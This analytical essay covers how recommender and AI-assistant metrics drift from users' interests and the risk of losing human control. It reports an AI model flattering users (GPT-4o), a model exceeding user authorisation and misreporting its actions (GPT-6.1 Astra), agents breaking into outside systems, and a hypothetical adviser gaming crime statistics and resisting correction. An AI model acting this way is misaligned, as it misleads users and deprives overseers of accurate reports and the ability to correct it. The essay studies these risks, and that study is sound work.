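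The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many had received harmful advice.

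OpenAI's case was a single bad update, withdrawn within days, rather than drift over years. But the process was similar. Engineers combined changes that looked good on a proxy and launched the result despite signs that it served users less well. The account is unusually useful as evidence because OpenAI described its own decision in detail soon afterwards. However, the company was explaining its own mistake, and it called its view of the causes an early assessment.

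The problem probably came to light so quickly partly because the change was abrupt. Regular ChatGPT users could compare its answers with those from the week before. If the same shift had arrived in twenty small updates over two years, users' idea of a normal answer might have shifted with it, and restoring the previous version would have undone only a twentieth of the change.

OpenAI's rollback returned users only to the version before the April update, not to the original GPT-4o of May 2024. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time. To find out whether earlier updates had also made the model more agreeable, the company could give every version, including the original, the same questions and compare the answers. If an assistant's developer has kept its old models, this is easier than it is for a social media company to recreate an old feed.

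## What keeps a recommender tied to its goal?

Social media and search companies can't rerun an old version as easily as an AI developer can, but they can keep a cumulative holdout, a group of users who get none of a series of revisions.

### Holdouts that withhold many revisions

In the earlier example, half of users say their last visit was worth the time, and each revision lowers that share by 0.1% of its value. The table shows how many survey answers a company would need to detect the loss, depending on how many revisions the holdout has missed.

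| Revisions withheld | Satisfied in the holdout | Satisfied with the current system | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49.95% | 16 million |
| 10 | 50% | 49.5% | 160,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 45.2% | 1,800 |
| 500 | 50% | 30.3% | 100 |

Detecting a loss ten times as large takes about a hundredth as many answers, so a group too small to test the effect of one revision can be large enough to test the combined effect of a year of revisions.

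This works only if the company asks both groups the question. If it compares watch time instead, and the 500 revisions raised watch time, the holdout's recommender will look worse. Companies can measure users' experience in a holdout. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Instagram compared users' reports of bullying with those of a holdout group. Recent product changes had made the reported bullying less severe but no less common.

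Spotify often uses a cheaper kind of holdout because maintaining an old version for long is expensive, according to *When Proxy Metrics Break*. The post is by Schultzberg, a Spotify data scientist, and appears on a site that also markets the company's testing software. After a successful A/B test, Spotify releases the change to 90% of users and leaves the other 10% on the old version for several weeks, long enough to measure six-week retention. But this method tests one change at a time, so it can't show what many small losses add up to.

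If a cumulative holdout shows a 5% loss after a year with 200 launches, engineers still don't know which launches to undo. A company could narrow the search by starting a new holdout every three months. If the group held out since January is 5% better off than users of the current system and the group held out since April is only 1% better off, most of the harm came from launches between January and April. Even then, a February launch might have become harmful only in combination with one from August. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of individual launches as a problem for future research.

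It is also hard to decide what the old version should be. If engineers freeze its model, it will become outdated as new videos and topics appear, which makes the current system look better than it is. If they retrain it on everyone's behaviour, it may pick up some of the drift it is supposed to reveal. Sigerson and colleagues note that if engineers keep the two groups' training data apart, the system in the experiment may behave differently from the one the company launches.

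### Better surrogates

Since most decisions can't wait for a holdout, companies also try to predict long-run effects more accurately. A surrogate index combines several short-run measures into one prediction of a long-run outcome. The simplest alternative, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate, is the short-run effect on the same outcome, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, analysts would use a revision's effect on viewing over two weeks to predict its effect over two months.

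Workshop participants said autosurrogates are often hard to beat. One reason is that the long-run outcome may include the short-run one, as with Netflix's 63-day average. Another is that participants mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run outcome would, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. When the simple measure already gives the right decision 95% of the time, a complicated one can't improve on it much. Managers also lose trust in a surrogate when nobody can explain why it moved.

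Autosurrogates work poorly when the outcome has no natural short-run version. A ten-day test can't measure whether someone is active each month, and a travel site may get too few bookings in two weeks for the data to be informative. Autosurrogates also tend to fail for new products, radical changes, and changes that raise revenue but reduce engagement.

For those cases, analysts can build a surrogate from ordinary records of what users did, or from past experiments. Ordinary records are plentiful, but Pandora's long ad experiment showed that estimates based on them can be biased and even have the wrong sign. These estimates can also look more precise than they are, because the margin of error doesn't include the bias. Still, two organisations at the workshop reported that decisions based on these surrogates mostly agreed with decisions based on the long-run result. This agreement is weaker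 evidence than it seems, because few companies have enough long experiments to detect where a surrogate fails.

Surrogates built from experiments avoid much of this bias, but they need at least as many long experiments as they have components. They may also work only for the kind of change tested in those experiments. For example, a surrogate built from notification tests could be badly wrong about a new ranking model.

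#### How teams break a surrogate

Even a good surrogate can fail once teams design changes to move it, as in the earlier case of sending notifications every seven days to raise engagement on day 7. Suppose past improvements to a music service's recommendations brought 100 extra likes for every 10 more listeners who returned the next month. A team then enlarges the like button and gets 200 extra likes. The surrogate predicts 20 more returning listeners, but the recommendations are no better, so perhaps only one more returns.

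Schultzberg has seen real experiments like this, in which a team raised a proxy by 20% and the long-term metric barely moved. He says retention could even fall if listeners come back to a library full of songs they don't much like. Models of "lifetime value", which predict how much a user will eventually be worth, can hide the problem. A team that sees only the prediction may not realise it has raised one input, such as likes, without giving users anything they value.

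He suggests showing teams each component separately and using several dissimilar proxies, so that a trick that raises one is unlikely to raise them all. But if every proxy measures engagement, they may all rise while users become less glad they visited.

#### Blending the proxy with the outcome

A company can also reduce its reliance on the proxy when it has better evidence. Chou proposes judging each test by a weighted average of its estimated effects:

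Blended result = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star)

The weight a depends on how closely the effects on the proxy and the north star have tracked each other in past experiments, and on how precisely the current test measures each effect. In a small test, the measured effect on the north star is mostly noise, so the proxy gets most of the weight. As the test grows, weight shifts to the north star. In one study of a Netflix programme, clicks, the proxy, were about six times as sensitive as plays, the north star. The best blend put all the weight on clicks in tests with up to about two million users per group. With five million, it put 52% on clicks and 48% on plays, and with 25 million, it put about 90% on plays.

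In tests large enough to give both metrics some weight, the blend had a higher expected return in plays than either metric alone. Rules that use only the proxy approve more useless revisions as tests get larger, but in simulations the blended rule's rate of such mistakes eventually fell as tests grew. A company with a poor proxy should therefore run fewer and larger tests, and one with an excellent proxy should run more and smaller ones.

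As a safeguard, the analyst drops any proxy for which past experiments imply a negative weight. However, the method corrects proxies only towards the chosen north star. If plays are a bad measure of what viewers want, a better blend of proxies will make the recommender more efficient at increasing plays.

#### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Some companies put surrogates into the ranking score as well as the launch rule. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, looked for behaviour that predicts whether people will come back.

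Researchers started with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers tried to identify that 4% with a model, based on what people did on a single day. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, the model would rank the person who became more active higher about 65% to 70% of the time.

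Some relationships changed direction depending on how the researchers prepared the data. When they compared each person's clicking with that person's own history, more clicking went with higher later activity. When they adjusted for how many images people had seen, more clicking went with lower later activity. Someone who had tried only the first method would have rewarded clicks. Saving images and exploring related ones went with higher later activity under both methods.

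Pinterest then added predictions of these deeper actions to its ranking score. In tests of three to four weeks, one version raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%.

Another version penalised images that people opened for less than a second. The overall figures looked good at first, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. After the limit was cut to half a second for them and kept at one second for everyone else, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups.

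Measuring for longer and looking at each group separately caught a misleading result here, but the goal throughout was the company's. Part of the case for the rewards is that people with longer sessions return sooner, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is only a correlation. Longer sessions can also come from content that people find hard to stop watching.

### Quality signals and surveys

A ranking score can include evidence about the goal that doesn't come from engagement, such as quality signals. Companies produce these signals by paying people to rate items, training a model on those ratings, or writing simple rules. Facebook, for example, has used how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook as a signal, since a site that depends on Facebook's feed may be good only at attracting clicks there.

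Some platforms look at who engages with an item. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments that drew responses from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with one side. Twitter's system for adding corrections to posts favours notes supported by people who usually disagree. Cunningham and colleagues report that many workshop participants believed quality signals increase long-term retention. The best public evidence for this is the Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier, in which using the signals reduced activity at first and increased it later.

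In item-level surveys, platforms ask users about a particular post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them. Because the platform picks respondents at random, the answers don't come mainly from the most active users and are harder for outsiders to manipulate than likes. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to "worth your time" in its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

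The main weakness is that few people answer, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, such a model would correctly choose which of two items a user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The tenth of items with the highest predictions would average about the 60th percentile of real ratings, compared with the 95th for a perfect model.

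A small advantage can still be valuable across billions of recommendations, but some of the model's errors are systematic. Several platforms found that the same model performed differently on subjects such as cats and politics. The models also use engagement to predict people's answers. If a model learns that people usually approve of posts they click "like" on, ranking by its predictions will partly mean ranking by likes again. To notice this, the company has to keep collecting real answers and checking the predictions against them.

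The wording of survey questions also affects the results. Participants often got significantly different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube therefore once offered answers ranging from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

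Companies can also choose a survey question because it gives the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to check those measures, but answers to a question chosen for this reason are weaker independent evidence than they seem.

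Multiple platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although not every survey did. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence about this correlation, but they consider wider use of item-level surveys and better signals of quality the most promising near-term remedies.

### Changing the metric before it goes bad

All these measures can become misleading as the recommender changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of incomplete metrics to ask whether designers can prevent this by reviewing the metric at regular intervals. At each review, the designers see the current state of the world and can keep the metric, replace it or switch the machine off.

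Reviews alone don't guarantee safety, because a wasteful machine could do enormous harm before the first one. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume again that the machine doesn't waste resources.

The designers can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At the next review, they check the sensitivities and choose again. Each step is guaranteed to help if the machine doesn't move too far between reviews.

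The earlier example starts from a chronological feed. Optimizing the proxy, ad revenue plus engagement quality, raises true utility until all four attributes reach 5, where utility peaks at 20. If the designers review the proxy when ad revenue and engagement quality are at 6, utility has fallen only to about 19.5, and they can switch to diversity and well-being. If they wait until the first two reach 7, utility is back at its starting value of 16.

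Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by also requiring the machine to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. At each review, the designers choose the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity and let the machine trade one for the other. Starting from the same feed:

| Step | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
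| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Trade diversity for ad revenue | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Trade well-being for engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

This process provably converges on a best possible state, given some assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint.

The result depends on the designers knowing how much every attribute currently matters, including community well-being, which they had left out because it was so hard to measure. The machine must also not interfere with the reviews, and it must be able to keep unmentioned attributes constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult when the list is long and partly unknown.

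The speed limit may be the hardest condition for a large company to meet. At Google's 2023 rate, a yearly review of the search metrics would come after almost 4,800 launches, and a quarterly one after about 1,200. Nobody knows how many launches it takes to move from the helpful range into the harmful one, so a company can't calculate a safe interval between reviews. It could at least schedule reviews by number of launches instead of by months, so that they become more frequent when launches do.

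Technical obstacles to faster updates are shrinking. At Pinterest, trying a new definition of a downstream reward used to take about three weeks because engineers had to recompute large tables of past behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that a new system cut this to about two days. The shorter wait makes it easier to replace a bad proxy, but also to try many definitions and keep whichever happens to raise engagement.

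### Letting people block a launch

A person may notice harm that no metric covers. In May 2025, after releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try models early and give direct feedback.

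OpenAI has since developed ways to measure some of these concerns. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, for which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also created new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance, in which people become too dependent on the chatbot. These are the company's own figures for an improvement it launched, so they don't show whether it would block a popular but harmful update.

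A better test came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less often on hard tasks, among other improvements, but was more likely to go beyond what users had authorised and to misreport what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

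This shows that OpenAI will now give up a planned launch because of how a model behaves. However, The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, so OpenAI didn't have to overrule good measurements. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. A slightly more flattering model that scored well on every test would be a harder case, and closer to what happened with GPT-4o.

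Vetoes are also better suited to large changes than to gradual drift. In the earlier model of launches, the average launch set the goal back by 0.08%, too little for anyone to notice by trying the product. But reviewers' judgement can help without being very accurate. Suppose their opinions of the revisions that pass the A/B test have a correlation of 0.3 with the revisions' real effects on the goal. If they reject the half they like least, the average remaining revision improves the goal by about 0.04%. If they reject only the tenth they like least, the average remaining revision still sets it back by about 0.05%, so an occasional veto slows the drift without stopping it.

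It is unknown whether reviewers reach a correlation of 0.3 on such small changes. A company could find out by recording their opinions before each launch and later comparing whole batches of approved and rejected revisions in long experiments that measure the goal. Without this check, a veto could replace a metric's bias with the tastes of a few employees.

### Giving users control

Users could correct a recommender where it lets them mute a topic, block an account or ask for less of something, but few do. Most platforms in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues said that only a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of its algorithmic feed, according to 2022 research. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent, but a tenfold rise from 0.5% would still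 reach only 5%.

A user control's default setting makes a big difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were shown by default. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure measures how many people prefer hidden counts, since some may never have noticed the setting. So even when a company gives users a control, it decides much of the outcome by choosing the default.

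User controls seem more useful as a source of data than as a way for people to fix their own feeds, because a few people's complaints can improve the feed for many who never complain. On Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But the company used signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to train a model to predict who would dislike the post. When it added these predictions to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

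This works only if the complaints are honest, so some platforms limit how much one person's reports can count, or consider giving less weight to reports from people who have misused the system. Some workshop participants hoped an AI assistant would let people describe what they want in ordinary language. Others doubted that users who won't press a feedback button would write a description.

### Missing measurements and wrong incentives

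Surveys, quality signals and surrogate metrics help a company that wants to serve its users but can't tell whether it is doing so. They would have helped Facebook little in 2020, because it already had a fix that worked in tests but wouldn't extend it if doing so reduced engagement too much.

Incentives within a company can have the same effect even if its leaders want something better. Schultzberg points out that teams are often judged every quarter, so by the time long-term data show that a gain was empty, the people who got credit for it may be working on something else. A cumulative holdout can change that incentive if the company measures the goal in it and bases the team's targets on the result, but not if managers look at the result only out of interest.

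A veto can work against a bad incentive because it changes who makes the decision, but only if the people who hold it don't lose pay or standing when they delay a launch. Replacing the proxy takes better measurement and a willingness to accept an immediate loss on the old metric, as YouTube did when views fell by 20%. User controls partly bypass the company's incentives, although the company still decides where to put them and what the default is.

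None of these measurements resolves a real conflict between the company's interests and its users'. If a holdout shows that a year of revisions raised revenue by 3% and lowered the share of visits that people found worthwhile by 3%, the company can still keep every revision.

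## Could drift go beyond the point where people can correct it?

Every remedy so far works only if people can find out that the recommendations have got worse and have the power to change them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that people could gradually lose both abilities.

Part I of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that do what their metrics reward, and Part II describes some that start to seek influence for themselves. Drift belongs to Part I because it doesn't require any system to have an aim of its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than one. Christiano acknowledges that there is no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing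 its proxy.

### The argument of Part I

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning improves people's ability to reach easily measured goals faster than their ability to reach other goals.
2. Companies and governments come to rely on systems that optimise measurable stand-ins for what people want.
3. As those systems get more powerful, the measures separate from what people want.
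4. The world becomes too complex for people to notice and repair the damage without help from systems that also optimise measures.

**Conclusion:** people permanently lose much of their influence over where society is heading, perhaps without ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

Christiano supports the first premise with the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between these two tasks because it can try far more strategies than a person could.

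The third premise resembles the formal model in which optimising an incomplete metric drives everything the metric omits to a minimum. The fourth is the most contentious. Christiano expects people to fix the early problems by improving the proxies and banning abuses. He thinks the repairs will eventually become so complicated that people hand them to systems that learn by trial and error, again using a measurable target. Many people would also be getting richer, so well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

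### An adviser that ranks policies

One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. Its public safety agency asks an AI adviser to rank four options by how few burglaries victims would report next year under each.

| Option | Actual burglaries | Share reported | Reported burglaries | Adviser's rank |
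|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer online report form | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 1 |
| Better locks and street lighting | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 | 2 |
| No change | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 3 |
| Neighbourhood officers whom victims trust | 8,500 | 60% | 5,100 | 4 |

The adviser's predictions are accurate, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone. It ranks the most effective option last because victims who trust the officers report more burglaries.

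An official would probably notice the effect of the longer form. Donald Hobson, who used this example in the discussion of Christiano's essay, expected people to catch such tricks quickly. The system would need many rounds of patches before it found a trick that people missed.

Even if reviewers reject most bad options, many can still get through if the adviser finds enough of them. Suppose the adviser finds 100 options that would sharply reduce reported burglaries. Twenty of them prevent burglaries and 80 only discourage reports. Reviewers approve all 20 good options and reject 90% of the others, which leaves 28 options, 71% of them good. A more powerful adviser then finds 8,000 ways to discourage reports but no new ways to prevent burglaries. The same reviewers still reject 90% of the bad options, but they now approve 820 options in total, of which only 2.4% are good.

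If the wider search had found good options at the same rate as bad ones, the share would have stayed at 71%. The third premise therefore depends on whether better search finds ways to move the measure faster than it finds ways to achieve the goal.

Police departments have had a similar problem without AI. Many in the United States use CompStat, which tracks crime and police activity and influences officers' promotion and pay. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, recounts that one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that crime had fallen by only about 40%. Interviews can't give a precise count, and Clarke also credits CompStat with making cities much safer at first. But the misreporting came to light partly because people could question the officers.

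### Three objections

Grue_Slinky, a user of the online forum LessWrong, raised three objections in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, without claiming that any was decisive.

The first comes from history. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution within a set of constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky thinks this story is typical because people usually apply a new tool widely, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there.

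One reply was that Dantzig could refuse the vinegar, whereas newer systems can act before anyone checks and make subtler mistakes. But an agency can also refuse its adviser's recommendation, so the subtlety of the mistakes probably matters more than the freedom to refuse. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a bad recommendation, but an official might need a survey of victims to see what is wrong with a well-written policy proposal.

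Another reply was that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps over 90%. There is no close historical precedent for that, so past counterexamples don't refute the argument, but it is also hard to test before it is too late.

Grue_Slinky's second objection was that machine learning was already widely used by the end of the 2010s, with no clear sign of the failure Christiano described. Others thought the signs were already visible. Zvi, a commenter on Christiano's original essay, suggested that Part I described current events. Someone replying to Grue_Slinky cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that algorithms designed to maximise clicks push people towards extreme views because extremists' clicks are easier to predict.

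The evidence supports only part of Russell's claim. The experiments on X and on Meta's platforms gave conflicting results on whether a feed algorithm shifts political opinions, and neither showed that an algorithm had made people more predictable. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric is a better example of Part I, because the company prioritized the metric over extending a promising remedy. But Facebook later changed how it ranked political posts, so it could still change course.

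The third objection was that machine learning has other weaknesses, such as a need for large datasets and a poor grasp of cause and effect, so it was unclear why the gap between what people can and can't measure should matter most. One respondent expected researchers to overcome the other weaknesses in time. He thought they would probably also build systems that do what people mean rather than what they measure, but that this was where they were most likely to fail.

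Tobias Baumann raised a related doubt in the thread under Christiano's essay, arguing that organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue harder-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to favour what is easy to measure. He was describing what would most likely go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works.

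Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the world of Part I would be unstable. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build more trustworthy AI and largely reverse problems like the pursuit of clicks on Facebook. If they could no longer reverse such problems, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said he thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe. He had also conceded that Part I was misleading about timing, because people might have only a short time to act.

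### Why people might notice and still not change course

Christiano's essay doesn't make clear why a society that noticed the problem couldn't fix it. Clarke proposes five obstacles, most of which don't require a hidden scheme.

Competition is one obstacle to correcting drift. If a police chief stops using the adviser, reported burglaries will rise and her career may suffer, even if she is right about its flaws. People who profit from a system can also lobby against restrictions. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Both problems are worse when it is unclear whether a system is making life better. Supporters can point to improving figures, while critics may have only a sense that life isn't as good as it could be.

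The fourth obstacle is dependency. If AI systems replace most doctors and lawyers, universities may stop training people for those jobs. Society might then be unable to switch the systems off without serious disruption, even if it had good evidence against them.

Finally, the systems might resist correction. Clarke describes a milder form of resistance that needs no long-term plan. A police service that minimises each day's complaints could offer better protection to people who don't complain. People would then complain less, which would raise the service's score and remove the evidence that something was wrong. A system that resisted correction as part of its own plan would belong to Part II.

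Clarke compares these obstacles with past events. Individual energy companies had reason to keep burning fossil fuels even after the scientific evidence on climate change was strong. Early farming may have made people less healthy, but farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers. Those communities then couldn't return to foraging and still feed everyone. Clarke regards these precedents as far from decisive. He chose cases in which people got stuck, and he suggests that researchers also look for cases in which they didn't.

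It is also unclear whether AI would make institutions harder to inspect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Clarke's post that machine learning systems are far easier to interpret than people. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that it seems easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. You can question the editor and her colleagues. Shah agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution, but he expected AI to replace individual people first.

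### When repeated correction works

Christiano himself gives the best reason for optimism. *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may make mistakes when circumstances change, but retraining corrects them before they add up to much.

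He expresses this as a limit on the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people would want:

Total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, T is the number of decisions, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a given one. The total value at stake grows in proportion to T, but the limit grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss shrinks over time. The table sets ρ and the constant to 1.

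| Delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 |

In the third row, the limit gives no protection, because the loss from one decision can't exceed 1 anyway. With the longer delay, the system needs 10,000 times as many decisions to reach the same average loss.

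Mathematicians can prove limits like this only for problems in which the error has a simple bowl shape, which excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but he describes his reasons as heuristic.

The limit applies to loss as measured by the objective the system trains on, and Christiano's proof assumes that this objective is perfect. He uses the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. Recommendations seem to fit that case, since one bad video wastes only a few minutes. But if a company trains its recommender on watch time, repeated correction will bring it close to the highest achievable watch time, whether or not viewers are glad they watched.

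Retraining therefore can't stop drift by itself. People also have to correct the metric, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and later added surveys. By the same reasoning, these larger corrections may work as long as people eventually see the harm, can still undo it, and have a source of information that the recommender doesn't control.

### Effects that arrive too late

Suppose a company launches 500 revisions a year, and each lowers the value of its recommendations by 0.08%. If the company discovers the problem after three months, the recommendations will have lost just under 10% of their value. If it takes two years, they will have lost 55%. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra ads, so a delay that long is realistic for some effects.

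Christiano acknowledges that people may learn which decision was best only years later, so he aims for a system that does as well as an aligned one would according to the best current expectations. This standard is reasonable when people form those expectations from independent evidence. If people form them from the metric that has drifted, the system can meet the standard and still do harm.

A faster decline isn't necessarily more dangerous. Clarke points out that people have less time to act on sudden damage but are more likely to do so. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, partly because the change was abrupt.

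### Damage that people cannot undo

The low-stakes argument also assumes that each decision does little lasting harm and that people can keep retraining the system. Christiano warns that a situation can become dangerous even if these conditions hold for every decision. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, the situation can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces".

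In the burglary example, the agency might first cancel its survey of victims because reported crime is falling. The next year it might let its analysts go because the adviser writes better reports. Neither decision does much harm at the time. The agency can replace the adviser later, but that won't restore the missing years of survey data, and new analysts will take time to learn how the city works.

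### Evaluators who depend on the system

The agency may be most vulnerable when it asks the adviser to judge the results of its own advice. Suppose the agency replaces the cancelled survey with the adviser's estimate, which assumes that victims still report half of all burglaries. After the agency introduces the longer form, reports fall to 4,000, so the adviser estimates 8,000 burglaries. The agency announces a 20% fall, although the true number is still 10,000. If it had hired the neighbourhood officers instead, the adviser would have estimated 10,200 burglaries, an apparent rise of 2%, even though burglaries would have fallen by 15%.

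A second AI system wouldn't catch the error if it relied on the same reports and the same assumption, but a modest survey could. If the city has 200,000 households and none is burgled twice in a year, 5% of households are burgled. By the usual rule for sample size, surveys of about 7,600 households each, before and after the change, could detect a real fall to 4%. The real survey answers that YouTube keeps out of its training data provide the same kind of check.

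*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could come to depend on AI. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The systems' decisions could be too complex for people to review without more AI. Society could drift away from what people want even if each system met its own local goal and the economy appeared to thrive by traditional measures. Companies that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to those that didn't.

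This argument is based on incentives, not on data about current use. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had already handed a small share of economic choices to algorithms for product recommendations, trading and logistics, but still guided most economic activity themselves. Lawyers were using AI to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. To track further change, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

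### Would everyone be fooled?

In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic accepts that AI could produce better-targeted content and artificial friends but doubts that this would deceive everyone about the state of the world. If people were going hungry while the economy served AI systems, a politician could win votes by saying so. This is a good reason to expect limits on drift when the harm is obvious, but a weaker one when people can't see the harm without good statistics. The history of climate policy also suggests that even a well-documented problem can persist for decades.

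*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that the dozens of people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries could limit their competition before they lost power themselves. If their AI systems did what they wanted, there is little reason to think everyone would lose control. This suggests that some people might keep reliable information about drift and the power to act on it. But they would use them for their own goals, which could differ from those of the people receiving the recommendations.

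Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario for including feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows the process down. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, so events could take different paths or reverse.

Facebook has already met some of this resistance from publishers and a whistleblower. Public pressure can make a company change its recommender, but the company still needs reliable measurements to know whether the change helped. For example, Facebook's demotion of sensitive subjects hurt high-quality publishers more than less trusted ones.
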